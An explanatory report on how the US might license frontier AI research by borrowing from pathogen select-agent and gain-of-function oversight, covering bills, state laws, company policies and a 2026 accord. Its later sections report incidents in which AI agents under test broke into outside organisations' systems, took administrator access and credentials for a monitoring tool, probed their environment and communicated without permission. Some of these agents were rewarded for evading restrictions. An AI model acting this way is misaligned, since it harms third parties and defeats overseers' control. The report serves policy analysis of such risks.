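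NTI wants the sponsors of two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, to agree on one text. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and NIST would test the screening systems, including against sequences designed by AI. NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so it evidently doesn't expect the current one to pass the legislation.

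An American law would not bind a foreign company that has no American customers. But many suppliers want American customers, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that rules on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. She also lists the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. That risk deserves attention when the law's strongest supporters include companies that would have to comply with it.

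### A reviewer that does not fund the research

Apart from screening, the legislative proposals concern who decides whether an experiment should go ahead. Under the July 2026 policy, the funding agency decides, with advice from the ITPRB. Reason (2025) noted that moving that decision outside the department that pays for the research would take an act of Congress.

The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to Redfield and Moffit, who support the bill, the president would appoint eight specialists in life sciences, biosafety and national security, subject to Senate confirmation. The board would decide whether an agency may fund research that could threaten public health and safety. A scientist whose work unexpectedly became high-risk would have to pause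 it within 24 hours and notify the agency.

A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 and sent it to the full Senate that September. Morgan Griffith sponsored a companion bill in the House. As of February 2026, the full Senate had not voted on its bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Supporters of separating review from funding argue that an agency whose purpose is to support science has an interest in approving it. They usually cite the EcoHealth grant, because NIH itself decided that the project did not need departmental review. Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, and his co-author also point to NIH's poor monitoring of the grant. An independent board would help more with approval than with monitoring, because it would decide whether a project could receive money, but the funding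 agency would still have to notice an overdue report.

The obvious worry is that the board would delay research. An earlier text, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), counted even the collection and surveillance of potential pandemic pathogens as high-risk research. Under that definition, a team seeking a grant to sample wild birds for dangerous flu might have had to wait for the board's decision, although health agencies rely on quick sampling to learn that a virus is spreading.

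The rules that protect the board's independence could also deprive it of expertise. The 2024 text barred anyone who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years, and allowed no more than four members to have ties to NIH's infectious disease institute, the Defense Department or three other agencies. These limits exclude many of the people who have reviewed this kind of research. CDC and APHIS officials raised a similar concern when GAO questioned the independence of the select agent programme.

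Like the ITPRB, the board would have power only over federal money, so it would not affect private laboratories. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Texas A&M University, proposes a single authority whose regulations would apply to all research in the United States, whoever pays for it. The authority would report to the president. The paper found that responsibility for laboratory safety and security was divided among at least eight federal programmes.

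The authority would take over the FSAP, register laboratories that do high-risk work and require all DNA suppliers to screen orders. It would also monitor purchases of equipment that has few uses outside pathogen research, such as the protective suits worn in level 4 laboratories. This monitoring might reveal a well-equipped unregistered laboratory, though probably not one like the laboratory in Reedley.

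Snyder and colleagues tried to limit delay. The authority's panel would review only work that could create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions would normally review other dual-use research themselves and send the results to the authority. The authority could suspend its requirements during an outbreak. A separate office would advise laboratories, and those that followed its advice would have legal protection.

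In support of a unified regulator, the white paper notes that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom regulate this research through fewer agencies and have life sciences at least as productive as America's. This is good evidence that a unified regulator need not seriously hinder research, but weaker evidence that one would make American laboratories safer. The white paper also concedes that few studies have tested whether existing safety requirements work.

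Their plan would leave CDC and NIH to write the technical manuals, so oversight would still draw on some of those agencies' knowledge. But the select agent inspectors would move out of CDC and APHIS, away from the scientists they now consult about unfamiliar techniques. The new authority would have to hire its own specialists from a biosafety workforce that the white paper describes as rapidly ageing.

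## Proposals to license AI research and the rules that exist

As of early December 2026, a company in the United States can begin training an AI model of any size without the government's permission. Some states make developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents or undergo audits, and the heads of six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Politicians and researchers have repeatedly proposed requiring a licence since 2023, but they disagree about what it should cover.

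### Which AI research?

A licence for "AI research" could apply to three different activities.

**Training the most capable models.** Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable ones. They usually identify these models by how much computing power training takes, sometimes along with the developer's revenue.

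**Giving a model a dangerous property in order to study it.** Safety researchers sometimes train a model to behave dangerously, such as by deceiving people, to find out whether their tests can detect the behavior. The online post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building such models. Another post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, compared this work to gain-of-function research and asked how anyone could test a detector for dangerous abilities without giving a model some of those abilities. Supporters can also argue that a virus made in a laboratory might never have arisen otherwise, whereas companies will keep building more capable AI whether or not anyone studies its dangers.

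These experiments can have unintended results. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code. Some of the models also became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

Politicians use the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and training its successor with little human involvement. This could speed up AI progress beyond what people can supervise. Frontier models already write some of their own internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

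A rule written for one of these activities can easily miss the others. Making a small model deceptive may take far less computing power than a threshold meant for frontier models. Automated research takes place inside a company, so a rule that applies only when the company releases a model may apply too late.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

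Between the two, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues, some of them employed by AI companies, published the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. It cited the FSAP as an unusual example of regulation that applies during research as well as after it.

Congress did not create a licence. President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs in October 2023, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that September to make developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, but Congress has not passed it. The less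 demanding parts of the 2023 plans, published safety standards and incident reports, are now law in some states.

### What AI writers borrow from the pathogen rules

The most detailed argument for basing AI licensing on the select agent rules is in *Catching bugs*, a report by Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They would require a licence during research and development, as the select agent rules do, but only for high-risk work. They argue that someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its developer releases it, much as a pathogen meant only for laboratory use can escape.

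They also think the FSAP shows that federal inspectors can understand advanced technical work if they receive regular training and outside advice, but doubt that the government could hire AI specialists as easily as it hires biologists.

They count the FSAP's decisions as part of their evidence that it works. From 2003 to 2016, when about 300 entities were registered, it suspended or revoked the registrations of ten. Between January 2014 and December 2021, it received 20 requests that met the definition of a restricted experiment and refused eight. That refusal rate is good evidence that approval is more than a formality, whereas the two approvals in 2024 could not show whether it was.

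Neither count shows how many accidents the programme prevented. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also relied on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme and believed in it. This evidence supports the claim that an agency can run a licensing system for known hazards, but it gives much less reason to think an agency could do so for hazards that nobody has yet identified.

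They recognise this problem and consider the FSAP's dependence on a list its main weakness. They prefer the Canadian system, which requires a licence for research on any potentially dangerous pathogen, even if it is newly engineered. Applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them, and stricter rules apply to pathogens on a list of known dangerous ones. For AI, they would likewise combine fixed checklists with case-by-case judgement. They would consider slowing or pausing development if nobody could judge a risk well enough.

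Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, instead borrow from the review of experiments. They rewrote the seven DURC categories for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They replaced the category for widening the range of hosts a pathogen can infect with one for lowering the cost of AI, which lets more people misuse it. The category for weakening immunity became one for outpacing the tools that identify machine-written text.

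They concluded that research on powerful language models should count as DURC, but did not call for a licence. They recommended testing for misuse, having independent testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and setting rules on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Their categories are probably too broad for a licence, because almost any improvement to a capable model makes it cheaper or more persuasive. They also acknowledged that a funding condition would not reach most large AI developers.

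A more recent paper, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), considers AI systems that carry out scientific research on their own. It treats the dispute over the H5N1 papers as a precedent for restricting what scientists share. Because anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, the paper proposes controlling computing power, which is harder to hide. Scientists doing sensitive work would use these systems only through monitored online services, open to trusted universities and government bodies after identity checks. These limits would apply to outside users, but the company that owns the system would need a separate check on its own research.

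### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The AI company Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels and introduced them in September 2023. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions:

- ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities.
- ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. It required stronger protection against theft of the weights and against misuse by customers.
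- ASL-4 and above were for more dangerous models that did not yet exist.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In effect, the company set itself licence conditions, but it also judged whether it met them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The levels remain, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved its notes on them to an appendix, where they stayed in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The main text now covers a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. According to Semafor, the company also dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant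 lead over its competitors.

External checking became somewhat stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic (2026) calls the whole policy voluntary. Unlike a registered laboratory, which must meet the conditions of its certificate whatever its competitors do, an AI company can change its own policy because a competitor is catching up.

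### The case against a licence

**Entrenching large firms.** Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, answered Anderljung's paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments, which could then dominate everyone else. He would regulate what people do with AI instead of who may develop it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton predicted in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of building capable models would keep falling until licensing could no longer contain them. They preferred to strengthen society's defences.

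The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. For example, the framework behind a draft federal bill from Anthropic would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An exemption would spare small companies the paperwork, but it doesn't answer Howard's objection, because only a few rich companies could still legally build the most capable models.

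**Harm to open research.** Many developers publish their models' weights so that others can study and adapt them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who favour DURC review, concede that it could obstruct this sharing and that newer research teams might struggle to comply. Supporters of open access add that wide use of capable AI could speed up work on defences. Those who want controls reply that developers can't recall published weights, so any check has to come before release. This argument strongly supports reviewing the release of a dangerous model, but gives little reason to license every experiment on models that are already public.

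A licence needs a clear boundary, and most proposals draw it at an amount of computing power. Sara Hooker, one of Anderljung's co-authors, criticised this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers find ways to get more from smaller models. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using computing power only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should examine more closely. Such a filter works for frontier training, but it would miss a small model that someone has deliberately made dangerous.

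**Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing research or computer code. The most useful account of these limits comes from Mark and Scher, who think government approval of models and secrecy for some AI research are both sound policies.

US courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print secret military research because the government had not shown that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher therefore expect a ban on publishing AI research to be hard to defend without firm evidence of danger.

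They think courts would be more tolerant of a licence to train or release a model. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with each other, but probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. Even if a court decided that weights were protected, it could accept a licence with clear criteria, quick decisions, a right to challenge those decisions in court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal.

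There is also some precedent for acting on a future risk. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to a licence than free speech law. Congress would have to pass a new law, because an agency could not create a licence under its existing powers. Ordinary rule-making may also be too slow for AI. Legislators can avoid much of the free speech problem by controlling experiments and leaving publication mostly alone, as the July 2026 pathogen policy does.

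### The law in December 2026

The rules in force or about to take effect rely on disclosure, audits and correction after the fact. None requires a developer to get permission before starting research.

| Rule | What developers must do | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents | Disclosure |
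| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois law | Undergo safety audits | Audit |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Disclosure and later correction |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing by law; signatories promise internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary audit |

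California's law comes closest to covering automated AI research. It requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Officials could learn about a dangerous research system from these summaries before the public does, but the requirement gives them no power to approve the research. California also passed laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

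In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union has stronger powers over models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, impose fines and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. But the AI Act generally exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, a stage at which the FSAP's rules would already apply to a laboratory.

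### The White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their public release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
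2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and oversees the response.

The first layer applies during training, so the accord covers part of the research stage. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it adds no regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and agree on what the auditor will test.

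The companies promised to meet regularly to set common standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If a regulator wrote the standards, the companies would have less need to agree on safety among themselves.

Even compulsory audits might not be enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants every frontier developer to be audited, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. An auditor who can't tell why a model behaves as it does can still check whether the company follows its own procedures, but that is weaker evidence that the model is safe than an understanding of its behavior would be.

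### Bills and drafts in Congress

Several federal proposals would go further than the accord. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers most of those below, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) covers the charter proposal.

| Proposal | Stage reached | When the government could intervene |
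|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in June 2026 | During development, internal use or deployment, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | When a model poses a severe, near-term risk, and only through a federal judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Planned | When a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers in September 2026 | Before advanced development continues, through a pause until a new agency exists |
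| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned | Before anyone builds a model capable of recursive self-improvement, through a ban until safeguards exist |
| National AI Charter Act | Published framework, not yet a bill | Before a company operates, and again before it releases a high-risk system |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work inside a company, much as the FSAP can suspend a registration, but the company would not have needed approval to start the work. The Secretary would have to discover the danger and show that it was imminent, perhaps with help from the incident reports and audits that the bill requires.

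Anthropic's draft sets a higher bar for halting a model. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if it foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to cause over $1 billion of damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders but could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic is also one of the companies the draft would regulate.

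Senate negotiators have also discussed a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

Only the National AI Charter Act would create a lasting licence. Democrat Pramila Jayapal modelled it on the supervision of national banks. Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. The Act also addresses the worry about entrenchment, because it would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But it does not define an "AI company", and having Congress vote on individual firms could make approval depend on their political connections.

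A charter would license the company instead of the experiment. A company with a charter could apparently begin a risky training run without further approval, as long as it did not release the result. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply before release, but only to systems that can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when people try to shut them down. The act would probably not cover a small model that researchers had trained to deceive them. No proposal in the table appears to require advance review of that kind of experiment, which is the closest AI equivalent of gain-of-function research.

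Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Her version would also leave stricter state laws in place.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans support rules for frontier models. But AP expects passing legislation to be difficult, because Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry and legislation moves more slowly than the technology. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time". A group of senior officials that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February.

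## Designing an AI research licence from these parts

Drafting a licence for AI research involves nine choices that the pathogen rules have already settled for laboratories. The possession rules are the better starting point for people, places and materials, and the July 2026 policy for judging experiments.

| Choice | Closest pathogen rule | Main difference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Select agent list and toxin limits | Nobody can list a dangerous model before someone trains it |
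| Holder | Registered entity with a responsible official | Work runs across rented sites and contractors |
| Staff | FBI security risk assessment | Software can gain access too |
| Weights | Tier 1 barriers and approved transfers | A copy leaves the original in place |
| Experiments | Restricted experiments | Routine tests can also be hazardous |
| Reviewer | ITPRB | There is no federal funder to advise |
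| Inspection | Unannounced FSAP visits | Companies can record almost everything a model does |
| Incidents | Immediate notice, full report in seven days | Victims may be outsiders who haven't noticed |
| Penalties | Suspension of part of a registration | Existing fines are too small to matter |

### How a model differs from a pathogen

A vial of anthrax is in one place, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them exactly without anything going missing. A thief can also take a trace of the bacteria and grow more, but that takes skill, equipment and time.

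AI models also have far more uses than dangerous pathogens. Few people outside research need plague bacteria, so strict control has little effect on the rest of the economy. With AI, the same model can be both a product and a hazard. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, also took part.

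AI companies often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, when the weights already exist, whereas a laboratory that orders a select agent knows what it will receive. Conditions on government funding would also do little, because most of the money for AI research is private.

Other differences make AI easier to license. Very few companies can afford to train frontier models, whereas the FSAP oversees 230 registered entities. Training these models takes large buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a training site would be much easier for officials to find than the Reedley laboratory was.

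These advantages largely disappear once training ends, because copying or altering a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. A licence is therefore most practical for large training runs and other work inside the companies that carry them out, and least practical for models whose weights are already public.

### What triggers the licence

A computing threshold works much like the limits on toxins. A holder can measure either quantity beforehand, so nobody has to predict what an experiment will produce. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and someone has to keep the threshold up to date.

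A capability test comes closer to the real concern. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But a company can't be sure whether a model will meet that definition until it has trained the model.

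The same bill would pause less capable "advanced" AI until a regulator is ready. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new AI secretary would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. This would avoid the long delays of the select agent list. But the bill also carries prison sentences, and the failed ricin prosecution showed that a crime must be worded exactly. The secretary would need to publish each new threshold as a number before anyone could fairly go to prison for crossing it.

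The best design probably combines a threshold with a list of experiments. A company would register before any training run above a published amount of computing power, and anyone would need approval for a few named experiments, whatever the size of the model. The list would include deliberately making a small model dangerous. Regulators would have little chance of finding a small team that ignored the list, so it would mainly affect companies and universities that want to obey the law.

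### Who holds it

An AI certificate could name the models, the work and the computing sites, much as an FSAP certificate names agents, activities and a location. It would have to allow several sites, because a company may train a model in one state and test it on rented machines in another.

The alternative is to license the company as a whole, as Jayapal's charter would. A charter is too loose to govern individual experiments, but her framework improves on the FSAP's responsible official. Broadband Breakfast reports that executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and that an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Personal liability would make it riskier for executives to keep quiet about an accident, as Texas A&M did.

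Contractors need licences too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The FSAP's rule that a recipient's own certificate must cover the agent being transferred would suit AI well, but the certificates should also state which company must check that the test site is isolated.

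### Which staff are cleared

The FBI check would transfer easily to AI research if Congress authorised it. It would cover anyone who could copy a model's weights or switch off the monitoring. It would cost little, but would probably be no better at detecting intent than it is in laboratories.

AI agents can also be insider threats, and background checks cannot screen them. During the July incident, AI agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

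The pathogen rule closest to what AI agents would need is the one requiring that cleaners and repairers without approval be escorted at all times. For an AI agent, the escort would be a monitoring system that can stop the agent's work and that the agent can't alter. A person would have to be accountable for that system, because people can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do.

### How to guard the weights

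A company can match the three barriers of a Tier 1 laboratory with locked rooms, separate networks and limits on how much data may leave. An inventory is much less useful for model weights, since a thief can copy them without changing the count. The equivalent record is a log of every time someone opens, copies or moves the weights.

The FSAP approves every transfer of a select agent. A company that serves customers from many data centres may copy a model too often for a regulator to approve each copy, so the regulator would have to approve sites and recipients in advance.

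Disposal is harder to verify. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. An inspector could confirm that the known copies are encrypted or deleted, but couldn't prove that no other copy exists.

Published weights need different treatment, because a law against holding them would make everyone who had downloaded them a criminal. The rule for infected poultry is a sensible precedent, since it covers the research facility but not the farmer. An AI licence could similarly exempt ordinary users of a public model and apply when someone uses it in a listed experiment.

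### Which experiments need approval first

Broad definitions can catch many ordinary projects, as the suspended tuberculosis grants showed, so the FSAP's short list of restricted experiments is a safer model for AI than the July 2026 policy's seven outcomes. An AI list might include:

- training a model to deceive people or evade monitoring
- testing a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off
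- letting a model design and train its successor with little human involvement.

The entry on hacking tests has no close equivalent in the possession rules, because the experiments those rules restrict concern what a laboratory makes. In the 2026 incidents, both companies were trying to measure what their models could already do, not to make the models more dangerous, and had turned off safeguards to get an accurate result. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

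Prior approval can't deal with a danger that appears during training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI in biology, recommends assessing a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards before research begins and again throughout its life. It also recommends considering safer alternatives. The best precedent for the later checks is the stopping point that NIH set for EcoHealth Alliance's hybrid viruses.

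OpenAI found in its investigation that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, AI agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission. The training process sometimes rewarded them for getting round restrictions. An AI research licence could set a maximum rate for such behaviour and require a halt above it. But this stopping rule would work only if the company could measure the behaviour while training was still under way, and OpenAI found the trend afterwards, using monitoring that it had improved with hindsight.

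### Who reviews, and how fast

An ITPRB advises a federal agency, but a privately funded AI project has no such agency, so its reviewer would need legal power to refuse permission. An in-house committee could prepare the case, as a university's review entity does, but its members would be judging their employer's main product.

Earlier pathogen policy left funding agencies to decide which experiments deserved tougher scrutiny, according to Reason. An AI law could repeat that mistake if it let developers decide which of their own experiments to submit for review. Anthropic's draft bill would bring in outside evaluators after the research has begun. According to Baker Botts, these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each developer and its models, and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Commerce should assign the evaluators, because a developer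 that chose its own could avoid evaluators who often raised objections.

A common objection to prior review is that it is too slow. The ITPRB has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of tasks models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, was doubling about every 4.2 months.

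| Period under the pathogen rules | Growth in task length if the trend held |
|---|---|
| 30-day urgent review | 18 percent |
| 90-day review | 63 percent |
| Three-year certificate | About 380-fold |

A 90-day review is tolerable for a single experiment. The model doesn't improve during the review, so the delay doesn't make the proposed experiment more dangerous. But it does make the results less useful, because the model will be further behind the ones in use by then.

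A three-year certificate is a much bigger problem. The trend may well slow, but even a few more doublings could make the original description of a company's models useless. An AI certificate should therefore expire when one of the company's models exceeds a stated test result, or on a set date if none does. The FSAP already works partly this way, since laboratories need approval for changes between renewals.

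### How to inspect the work

FSAP inspectors can arrive unannounced and decide what to look at. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident had less freedom. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, produced a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the earliest warning signs, which appeared in May. An AI research licence should let inspectors choose which dates they examine.

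AI inspectors would have much better evidence than laboratory inspectors. A company can keep a record of every step a model takes, so inspectors could retrace an incident in a way that isn't possible when a laboratory seal leaks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, some about three months old, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Inspectors could check random samples of such records, much as the ITPRB may audit scientists' statements that their work is not covered. The company would have to store the records where its models can't access them.

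Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish these records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publishing them would let many more people look for problems but could expose weaknesses in the victims' systems. Giving inspectors confidential access would avoid most of that risk.

Occasional inspections may not be enough for work that changes every week. AP lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading ideas in Congress, though lawmakers have not agreed on what a final bill should contain. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further and give the new AI department complete access to companies' computer systems and data centres, as Wilkins reports. Such access would make concealment difficult, but it would also give thieves another way to reach the weights,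 so inspectors should examine models on the company's premises and take no copies away.

### When to report an incident

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page, a laboratory must give notice immediately when it discovers any escape of a select agent from containment, and file a full report within seven days.

The 2026 incidents show how much depends on what counts as discovery.

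| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff first noticed models reaching the internet without permission | Late May | 23 July |
| Break-ins at other organisations | 9 to 13 July | From April |
| Company identified the break-ins | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company notified the victims | Hugging Face by 21 July; others later | 27 July; one still not reached on 30 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

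OpenAI reported quickly if the count starts on 20 July. It told the public the next day, and its preliminary account might have satisfied the seven-day rule, although the full technical report took until 26 August.

But the models had already escaped containment in May. If unauthorised internet access counts as a release, OpenAI should have told a regulator at least seven weeks before it told the public. OpenAI had another chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

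OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of what an internal team had seen in May. A reporting duty might have helped even if the regulator had done nothing, because someone like a responsible official would have had to collect such observations in one place.

An early report could also have helped the victim. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A regulator that had known since May about AI agents escaping from OpenAI's tests would at least have known to ask OpenAI.

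Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw the first signs of the break-ins, and it published an account within seven days of identifying them. It notified the affected organisations three days after identifying them, over a weekend, which is slower than the select agent rule's "immediately". The longer delay was in detection, since about three months passed before anyone noticed the first break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

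A deadline can speed up a report only after someone has noticed the incident. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and Meta also reported break-ins by its models in the following weeks. An AI regulator should warn every other licence holder as soon as it receives a serious report, and be able to order them to search their own records.

The reporting duty also has to apply before a model goes on sale. The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack never reached the market. The select agent duty is the better precedent because it covers laboratory work from the start.

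An AI version would add a duty to tell the affected organisation at once. Because companies run so many tests, it would also need a simple way to close trivial cases, as the FSAP has for low-risk releases.

### What to penalise

Fines on the scale of the Bioterrorism Act's would mean little to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. Hawley's bill for federal testing sets fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). Wilkins reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders and ten-year industry bans for individuals.

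For most serious breaches by a licensed company, partial suspension is probably more useful than any of these. Just as the FSAP can suspend one building or team, an AI regulator could stop one model's training, or all hacking tests, without cutting off customers who depend on a different model. Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations, which shows that a company can stop one kind of work quickly.

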